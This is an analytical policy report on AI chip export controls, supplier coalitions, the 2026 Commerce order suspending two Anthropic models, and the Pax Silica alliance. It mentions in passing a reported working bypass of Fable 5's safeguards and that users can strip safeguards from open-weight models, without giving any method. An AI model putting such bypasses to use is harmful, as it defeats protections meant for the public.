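The Shapley value does not predict prices, since it treats every order of joining as equally likely. Two memory makers with plenty of spare capacity, for example, might undercut each other until they earned almost nothing. However, economists who model the problem differently also find that dominance matters disproportionately. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) finds that economies of scale and specialisation strengthen a dominant country because they make its rivals' products poor substitutes. It also finds that the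 country's power grows especially fast as it approaches control of the entire supply of an input. The last few per cent of supply therefore add a great deal to a coalition's power, and its customers can gain much of their security by buying a modest share of the input elsewhere.

A coalition needs more members to supply chips under a standard than to deny chips to those who reject it. In the original example, it needs the lithography company, the foundry and a memory maker to supply chips. Either the lithography company or the foundry can block supply alone. The memory makers can block it only if both refuse, because customers would otherwise turn to the one still selling. A coalition can stop production if it includes every supplier at any one stage. If it includes most of the suppliers at every stage but not all of them at any stage, it can only raise prices and cause delays.

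A coalition built on a few sole suppliers has strong power over outsiders, but any of those suppliers can easily use the same power to hold up its own partners. If the foundry objects to a proposed standard, the other members will probably have to change it, because they cannot supply chips without the foundry.

### When it pays to join

An outsider will join if access to the members' supply (A), minus the cost of compliance (C), is worth more than its best alternative outside the coalition (O), so that A − C > O. The table shows this calculation for a state that wants chips for a national data centre and a memory maker that needs new lithography machines, using invented amounts in billions of dollars.

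| | Access (A) | Cost of compliance (C) | A − C | Outside option (O) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer state | 20 | 3 | 17 | 8 | Joins |
| Memory maker | 30 | 8 | 22 | 25 | Stays out |

The buyer state's outside option is a mix of weaker chips and rented computing time. That option is worth 8, so the state would accept compliance costs of up to 12. The coalition could make its standard much stricter and still keep this customer, at least until another supplier offered something better.

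The state's decision also depends on whether it trusts the members. Suppose it fears that they will cut off its access over an unrelated quarrel after it has complied. If it puts the chance of this at 50%, access is worth only 10 billion on average. Subtracting the 3 billion cost of compliance leaves 7 billion, which is less than the 8 billion it gets by staying out. It therefore stays out, even though the chips and the standard haven't changed, and it would do the same at any chance above 45%. This may be why Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant country can benefit from committing to limit its own coercion. The commitment attracts participants, which helps the country preserve its power.

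The memory maker would lose mainly sales by complying, because it would have to refuse customers who ignore the standard. It can earn 25 by keeping its old machines and selling to everyone, compared with 22 if it joins. The coalition could offer a subsidy of more than 3 or wait. Old machines become less competitive each year, and the company will want to join once it would earn less than 22 outside the coalition. Waiting is risky if a non-member is building its own lithography machines, since these would raise what the company could earn without joining.

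A state might also join to get the chips and then secretly break the rules. That depends on the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty, so A − C > O is not enough to ensure that it complies.

### What climate clubs suggest

William Nordhaus made a similar calculation for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Each country pays the full cost of reducing its own emissions but receives only a small share of the benefit, so it prefers to let others cut theirs. He estimates that countries acting separately would set carbon prices at around a tenth of the efficient level. Voluntary coalitions help only slightly. In a simple version of his model with identical countries, no coalition of more than three members is stable.

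Nordhaus proposes a club whose members each maintain a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff is meant to make staying out of the club expensive, and it does not depend on a product's carbon content.

The United States is an example of this effect, with a carbon price of $25 a ton and all high-income countries considered as participants. Without a tariff, it would lose $1.2 billion a year by joining, counting the cost of cutting emissions and the climate damage avoided, and gain $7 billion from other countries' efforts by staying out. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $35.5 billion by joining and lose $8.6 billion by staying out, a difference of $44.1 billion. Much of this comes from tariffs on countries that are still outside, and that income disappears as they join. Even so, with a 2% tariff and every other region already in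 the club, the United States would lose $10 billion a year by leaving.

Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joined. At $25 a ton, a tariff of 2% or more persuaded every region to join. At $50, a 5% tariff brought the club to more than 90% of the possible efficiency. At $100 the club mostly failed, because cutting emissions was so expensive that many regions preferred to pay the tariff. With few members, the tariff also applied to less of the non-members' trade. Nordhaus also ran simulations that started with a coalition of the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol. Without penalties, the coalition collapsed every time.

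The comparison with AI is useful mainly as a warning against asking states for too much. A coalition could probably get many states to accept a reporting standard in return for chips. If it asked them to give up a valuable capability, they would have to give up more for chips of the same value, and some would go without. Chips also meet one of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club, since members can exclude outsiders, though not always at low cost.

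In the model, a small tariff makes the country that imposes it richer, so members want to carry out the penalty. This is a serious difference from refusing to sell chips, which loses money for the chip company and its shareholders, suppliers and government. The model also assumes that countries change trade law to permit the tariffs and that nobody retaliates, but a state that controls important minerals could retaliate against chipmakers rather effectively.

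AI harms may not add up as emissions do. A climate club that covers most of the world achieves most of the possible benefit, because one extra emitter adds only a little warming. But if a single developer could use an AI capability to cause a catastrophe, a club that covers nearly everyone may still fail. Nordhaus leaves catastrophic thresholds out of his model and notes that they would raise different problems.

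Withholding advanced chips from a state has one advantage over imposing a tariff, because it reduces the state's capacity to train the models that the standard covers. A tariff penalizes a polluter but leaves its power stations running. Chips also have few producers, so each member of a coalition can more easily threaten to stop cooperating if another cheats. Nordhaus doubts that such threats can hold a large group of countries together.

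### Tests of a credible coalition

A credible coalition can supply what others need, can withhold it, and has reason to do so when someone breaks its standard. The following tests help to identify one:

- **Supply covered.** The members can provide the complete product between them, and they include every important supplier at one or more stages. A large average share across all stages is a poor substitute.
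- **Few substitutes.** Outsiders would need years to replace what the members sell. Rented computing time, stockpiles and older chips all count as substitutes, as does a weaker model that is good enough for the customer's purpose.
- **Aligned interests.** Each member gains from the standard after subtracting its own lost sales. Members that lose heavily need compensation from the others, or they will press for exceptions.
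- **Visible breaches.** Members can tell when a customer or another member has broken the standard, soon enough to act before the next delivery.
- **Willingness to withhold.** Governments have the legal power to stop supply, and they would use it against a large customer or a friendly state. Nordhaus's tariffs pay for themselves, but a chip embargo has to survive complaints from the companies that lose the business.

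## Attaching conditions to chips and models, and the ways around them

A government that licenses sales of a scarce chip can ask for something in return, but it loses that bargaining power if it refuses every sale. The United States has the most developed system for attaching such conditions, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences.

### From application to withdrawal

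Suppose that an American company wants to ship AI servers to a data centre abroad. The sale goes through six steps:

1. The exporter checks whether the servers are on the control list. The need for a licence depends on the item, the destination, the use and the user, as Freshfields explains.
2. The exporter applies to BIS. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications, according to S&P Global (2026).
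3. BIS refuses, approves, or approves with conditions on security, use and reporting.
4. The servers ship, and the exporter or the buyer begins to file any reports that the licence requires.
5. Officials can visit the site or ask for records, to see whether the chips are still there and who is using them.
6. If someone breaks the conditions, BIS can revoke the licence, refuse the next one or put the company on a blacklist.

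Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, BIS has since January 2026 considered exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China case by case, where it used to presume that it would refuse. Applicants must certify that a sale won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from American customers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers get. Licence holders must also document who uses the chips, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised outsiders from using them remotely.

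These conditions protect American supply and keep certain users out, but they don't cover how a buyer tests its models. BIS could add a clause requiring the buyer to follow a testing standard for any frontier model it trains on the chips. It would have trouble enforcing that clause, because inspectors can count chips but can't see what someone has already trained on them.

### Foreign-made goods

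BIS's "foreign direct product" rules let it require a licence for a chip made in Taiwan. They apply American export law to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant that depends on American equipment. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American tools, so the rules cover nearly all advanced chips. In January 2025, BIS revised the rule for advanced computing, which now applies to every destination.

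Washington mostly persuaded its allies to write their own controls on chipmaking machines. The Dutch government had kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019 by not granting a licence. After talks with the United States in early 2023, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did so for its more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines in September. The United States extended its own rules to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024 but exempted exports from countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands.

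That exemption works much like mutual recognition, since the United States accepts Dutch and Japanese licensing in place of its own. It also gave the two governments a reason to keep their controls aligned with American ones, because their companies would otherwise need American licenses as well. But the three governments only had to agree on a list of machines, which is much easier to match across borders than a method for evaluating AI models.

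### From country tiers to individual deals

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious American attempt to attach conditions to chips. BIS issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and sorted the world into three tiers:

- Eighteen allies and partners could import advanced chips without a licence, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains.
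- Most other countries faced national limits. The ordinary limit was about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027.
- China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained shut out.

Data centre operators could exceed the limits by becoming "validated end users". An American company, or one from certain allied countries, could obtain a single authorisation to build data centres around the world. Authorised companies would have to meet baseline security requirements from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule therefore offered more chips to companies that followed a published standard. The rule also put export controls on the weights (trained parameters) of closed AI models.

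Most of the AI Diffusion Rule never took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) welcomes the repeal and argues that the rule drove allies to negotiate with hardware suppliers outside the United States. Some may have done so, but they had few alternatives because Nvidia and the other American designers supply so much of the world's AI computing power.

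The administration then negotiated individual deals, the best known of them in the Gulf. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Press reports described a preliminary agreement under which the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati AI company G42. In return, the Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones, prevent diversion of the chips, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, also announced purchases from Nvidia that week.

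The licences came more slowly and covered fewer chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. For G42, this was about a third of what the reported agreement would have allowed it in one year. Each approval still exceeded the Diffusion Rule's ordinary limit for a whole country, because a GB300 is more than twice as powerful as an H100. The approvals were subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (quoted in Morgan Lewis, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, 2026). That phrase is too vague for a third country to copy the requirements or judge whether G42 had met them.

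In July 2026, the Commerce Department went further and eased its export rules for the Emirati government. According to Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, the change could allow that government to obtain a wide range of sensitive technology, including AI chips, without a licence. This is a valuable reward for a partner, but it gives up leverage because BIS can't attach conditions to a licence, or revoke one, when none is required.

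### The rules in late 2026

BIS was tightening its rules for other countries. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries for 18 months before that, though Trump administration officials disagree about whether the rules ever had such a gap.

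A broader rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) wants it to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. This applies worldwide.
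- Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence. Sales to companies with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter has to report them.
- Most of the Diffusion Rule is formally gone, including the control on model weights.

The threshold for "significant" computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips can serve many customers but are far too few to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold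 by dividing a customer's work among them.

Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The new rule works around this by attaching the condition to the chips. A cloud provider in Malaysia that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has to consider which customers it will serve with them. The same method could apply an AI standard to cloud providers, such as a duty to report very large training runs.

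### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The government then learned of the Amazon report on a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

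On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

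Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS can privately tell one company that it needs a licence. The Commerce Department had used such letters before for chips and chipmaking tools, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received no specific details of the threat.

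Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department the following Monday to negotiate. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day.

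In exchange, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models and to report malicious activity, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), who saw Lutnick's letter. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company failed to keep its commitments. Anthropic also published four commitments: early government access to its most capable models and their safeguards, rapid warnings about serious bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a shared industry standard for security and evaluation. The last would be voluntary on paper, but Anthropic promised it just after losing and regaining the right to sell its best models.

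The legal basis for the order was weak. A customer who sends a prompt and gets a reply never receives the model's weights or code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a "release" of technology. The government could answer that a rival can train its own model on the replies, a practice called distillation. But under export law, giving compiled software to foreigners in the United States is not a release, even though someone could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Congress was considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked the power. It also finds no precedent for a worldwide ban on these grounds, since the military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries.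 On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The November rule did not settle the question, because it regulates chips and repeals the control on model weights. To withdraw another model in the same way, the Commerce Department would probably need another private letter and the same disputed reading of the law.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, and that such letters do not need the interagency review that licences do. He also made clear that the order was a warning to other developers. S&P Global reports that he said companies now know BIS can restrict who gets their models if they skip the voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release.

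The order got an American developer to cooperate within three weeks. The security case for it is harder to accept, because in Anthropic's own tests every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in the Amazon report. If those tests are right, the ban denied foreign intelligence services very little that they could not get elsewhere.

Cameron Kerry, a Brookings scholar who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that the order did serious damage abroad. He says it undermined the administration's own plan to have the world adopt American AI systems, hardware and standards. He compares the order to the Snowden leaks about American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to them, and foreigners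 concluded that it applied to everyone else. Kerry believes that a ban on all foreign nationals similarly treated allies as adversaries and encouraged them to treat the United States the same way.

The distrust after Snowden lasted for years. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring data to the United States, and American companies faced European competitors that advertised their independence. Kerry notes that some 46 countries are now putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, and that the EU's technology chief called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, concluded in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government's decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind its AI export programme.

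Kerry is probably right about the direction of the effect, but his evidence is little help in estimating its size. Many of those 135 projects must have begun before June, and most countries still need American-designed chips to carry them out. The order gives these countries more reason to look for another model than another chip, since models are much easier to replace. But it also makes accepting American conditions riskier for any foreign buyer. Kerry would reduce that risk with a clear federal law, more transparency and joint safety reviews with allies, which would also help foreign governments predict what an American standard requires.

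### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smuggled chips may account for around a third of China's AI compute. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang testified in December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. House Democrats are seeking records on the Megaspeed case, an investigation in Singapore, amid questions about whether officials mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

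A standard that depends on a licence condition fails when chips are smuggled, because the final user never agreed to the condition. Standards that customers enforce still apply. A developer that trained its model on smuggled chips still has to meet European rules to sell in Europe, and may not want an auditor to see its data centre. Technical checks on a chip's location could also help, if suppliers build them in.

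Renting chips was easier and, until recently, generally legal. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that they used remotely, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). According to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a vendor's blog post, the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent signed contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 through a Japanese provider. Even if a Blackwell chip were no faster than an H100, INF Tech's deal would be three times the new American threshold.

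Companies can avoid standards that bind only the owner of the chips by renting compute. Standards for cloud providers, such as requirements to identify customers and report large training runs, still work in that case as long as the provider needs more American chips. The November rule relies on that need. It also depends on what exporters know about a data centre's customers, and it appears not to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, where no export takes place.

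### Substitutes and retaliation

A state that rejects American conditions can buy Chinese chips instead, but not many. Huawei is expected to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Chinese developers want most of it. A small country could still run a government chatbot or a modest national model on Huawei chips and ignore an American standard for such systems. A standard for the largest training runs would last longer, because anyone outside China who wants hundreds of thousands of chips has to buy American designs.

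China can also discourage enforcement of the conditions by restricting its own exports. It dominates the refining of rare earths, which manufacturers need for chipmaking equipment and many other products. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October it announced a rule, modelled on American export rules, under which some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the October rule, and the United States suspended a new rule that extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies.

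BIS added no one to its export blacklist between October 2025 and July 2026, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global. The timing is consistent with China's threat having worked, but doesn't prove it. Chinese retaliation mainly defeats standards that Washington would have to enforce against China or large Chinese companies. It protects a data centre operator in Malaysia or Brazil much less, because China has little reason to risk a trade war on the operator's behalf.

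### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest to control, because there is no shipment to stop or account to suspend. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculates from benchmark scores that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated a wider gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity, which is probably the better figure for judging an order like the one against Anthropic. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that many Chinese systems have fewer guardrails than Fable 5 and that American export controls do not apply to them.

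Companies outside China already use these models widely. Sureka, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that in early June 2026, before the Anthropic order, Chinese models held four of the top five places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost about a sixtieth as much as Anthropic's models. OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most, so the ranking exaggerates China's share of the whole market. But in November the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among American companies that had adopted Chinese open-weight models, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

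Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer can't recall the copies. Standards that limit what a model may do therefore don't work for open-weight models, nor do standards that depend on the developer monitoring how customers use them. Standards for the organisations that use AI remain much more effective, because a hospital or bank has to follow its own regulator's rules whichever model it runs, and a ministry can still require test results before it buys. Compatibility protocols also remain effective, since an open-weight model is more useful if it connects to everyone else's tools.

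If open-weight models stay as far behind closed models as they are now, a limit that applies only to closed models delays the spread of a capability by roughly three to seven months. That may be long enough for software companies to fix the flaws a new model can find, provided they get access to it first. To delay the spread longer, the United States would need the Chinese developers who release the open-weight models, or their government, to agree.

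## The coalition led by the United States

The United States built its chip controls mostly on its own export law, with help from the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking machines. In December 2025, the State Department began recruiting a much larger group of governments to Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. It had 24 signatories by June 2026, including the home countries of Nvidia, ASML and the leading memory makers. But its declarations contain no AI standard that a government or company could comply with.

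### What the signatories agree to

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about 500 words long. Its signatories "recognize" that AI matters for their prosperity and security, "encourage" partnerships at each stage of the supply chain, and "seek" to build trusted data centres and cables.

A few sentences are closer to promises. The signatories will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices and to make investment more secure. They also acknowledge that they should cooperate in enforcing their respective policies on sensitive technologies.

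The text does not require governments to take specific actions by specific dates, and it contains no penalties or technical standards. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that the European Commission has confirmed the text is a political statement without legal force.

The declaration has no admission rules. In practice, the United States seems to recruit countries that have something the others lack, as the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* explains. For example, Australia has minerals, Sweden makes 5G equipment, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and a lot of capital. At least three members have committed money from their sovereign wealth funds.

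In return, members get "concierge" help with buying American AI products and, according to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026), access to shared investment opportunities. However, the Atlantic Council notes that foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the Commerce Department's AI export programme, which makes it less attractive to partners that want to sell as well as buy.

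### From seven signatories to 24

The table combines the lists in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) and Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*.

| When they signed | Signatories |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
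| Before the June 2026 summit | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, United Arab Emirates |
| At the June 2026 summit | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama |

The Atlantic Council, writing before the June summit, reports that the Netherlands attended in December without signing and then stayed out despite repeated American requests. Some accounts instead count it as a founder, including NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, which lists it among the governments that signed in December. The Dutch signature in June mattered more than most because the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports.

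The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the whole EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The EU counts as one signatory, alongside five member states that signed for themselves. France is not one of the five, and it has described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report that Tao cites. France objects that the initiative works against the EU's plan to depend less on foreign technology suppliers.

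The summit took place on 25 June, while the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic still barred all foreigners from using two of the best American models. Ten new signatories nevertheless endorsed a text about access for trusted partners. Either the order didn't worry them much or, more likely, signing required so little of them that they did it despite their worries.

Taiwan has not signed, but it sent guests to the first summit, as did Canada, the EU and the OECD, and has since made a separate statement. The Atlantic Council calls it a "nonsignatory partner". This arrangement probably spares the members a quarrel with Beijing over Taiwan's status, but it leaves Taiwan, where TSMC is based, without a formal place in the group.

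### One broader text and one narrower one

News reports often treat two later texts as part of the same agreement. They have different signatories and serve different purposes:

| Text | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 24 by June 2026 | Securing AI supply chains |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | June 2026 | 35 | AI policy that favours growth |
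| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure |

The second of these, often called the AI Opportunity Statement, came out of the June summit. At least 11 of its 35 signatories have not signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The statement is largely symbolic, but it gives some idea of which standards the group might accept. A common method for measuring what models can do would fit easily with pro-growth policies, unlike a limit on what developers may build.

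The San Francisco Declaration is narrower and more practical. Governments signed it on 15 November at a retreat in San Francisco convened by Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica. Early press reports omitted some signatories. According to the State Department's list, reproduced in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the ten signatories are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

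Those ten agreed to protect two kinds of assets. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that would give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that manage them. The signatories also proposed five working groups:

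- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important industries
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply chain security
- security and resilience of AI technology

The State Department says that the declaration gives the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it", but the baseline is very general. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) says that the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export limits. Two governments could apply the definition of a sensitive technology to the same machine and disagree in good faith about whether it qualifies. An American exporter, by contrast, can calculate whether a data centre's Chinese customers exceed the threshold in the November chip rule.

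Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines were protesting a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. The Philippines is a member of Pax Silica but did not sign in San Francisco.

### The missing Dutch and Taiwanese signatures

Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is among the ten signatories. The Financial Times had reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission would probably sign within days. But on 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still counted only the United States and nine others.

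European governments had objected before the retreat. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) lists vague definitions, risks to their freedom to regulate, and a dispute over the word "superintelligence". The State Department now uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where most governments say AI. The EU has a long statute on artificial intelligence, so its officials have good reason to be careful about a second term with no agreed definition.

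The missing signatures have little immediate effect on who can buy advanced chips. The Dutch government already controls exports of ASML's best machines, and American law applies to nearly every advanced chip that TSMC makes, so Washington can stop a shipment from Taiwan without a formal agreement with Taiwan.

They matter more for what the working groups write. The ten might agree on a security standard and want chipmakers to supply only customers who follow it. The ten are home to Nvidia, the other American designers, and all three leading makers of high-bandwidth memory, but not to ASML or TSMC's main factories. In the earlier Shapley example, the lithography company and the foundry together had two-thirds of the bargaining value even when the memory makers acted as one. (That example left out chip designers, so it understates the ten's bargaining value.) The governments with power over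 those two companies would have had no seat on the committee that wrote the standard. They could decline to apply it, or ask for changes after the text was finished, when changes are most awkward.

The ten include five countries that the old AI Diffusion Rule had put in its second tier: India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates. The Atlantic Council reports that India, Singapore and the Emirates resented the suggestion that they should stay at least a generation behind the leading technology. Pax Silica has given them a better position than the rule did, which may explain why they signed sooner than the Europeans.

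### A fund and a pilot in Panama

In March 2026, the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure, and hoped to attract private and sovereign wealth money. Bureaucracy Times, a little-known news site, could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Even the full amount would be less than the $301 million that BIS wants for enforcement.

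The State Department also wants to track shipments, starting in Panama. On 12 August it invited bids to build a cargo-verification platform called the Silicon Highway, and closed applications eight days later. The platform would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and use cryptography to verify shipments. An AI system would compare the records and estimate each shipment's risk. Customs officers could then inspect suspicious cargo and let qualifying shipments through faster, though their own country's law would still govern their decisions.

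The department described a commitment of up to $50 million for the pilot and a possible expansion to other countries, but the public listing gave the estimated total as $0. Bureaucracy Times says this discrepancy needs explaining but does not take it as proof that the money is missing. It could not verify that anyone had won an award by 17 November.

If it works, the platform would make smuggling harder, since smugglers rely on false paperwork. But Panama is an odd place to look for smuggled AI chips, because the best-known investigation is in Singapore and Chinese companies have mostly used data centres in Southeast Asia. The platform would also miss rented computing time, because renting involves no cargo.

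The Panama project could still produce the coalition's first real technical standard, largely by accident. The State Department named no preferred standard for connecting the platform to other systems and let applicants propose their own. If other ports join later, they will probably have to use the format the winning applicant chose for Panama. Companies that cannot get trusted-shipper status would then have slower deliveries under a standard that no international committee had discussed.

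### The letter about China

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and then joined China's rival framework for AI cooperation. It is the only country known to have joined both. The decision alarmed officials in Washington because Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals that advanced chips need, according to a Reuters report that Stanciuc summarises.

In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter telling partners they could not belong to both groups. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it read. It called signing the Pax Silica Declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment." The draft did not mention China by name.

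Reuters could not establish when the State Department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first. The department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". It is still not publicly known whether partners received a final version, so there is no formal response from them to assess. Kazakhstan and 13 other members, including Germany and Norway, did not sign in San Francisco in November, so nothing can be inferred from Kazakhstan's absence.

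The draft's basic problem was that no signatory had promised to avoid other groups. The Pax Silica Declaration, which the letter described as a commitment, has no exclusivity clause. The department also planned to send the letter to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, at least 11 of which had not signed the declaration.

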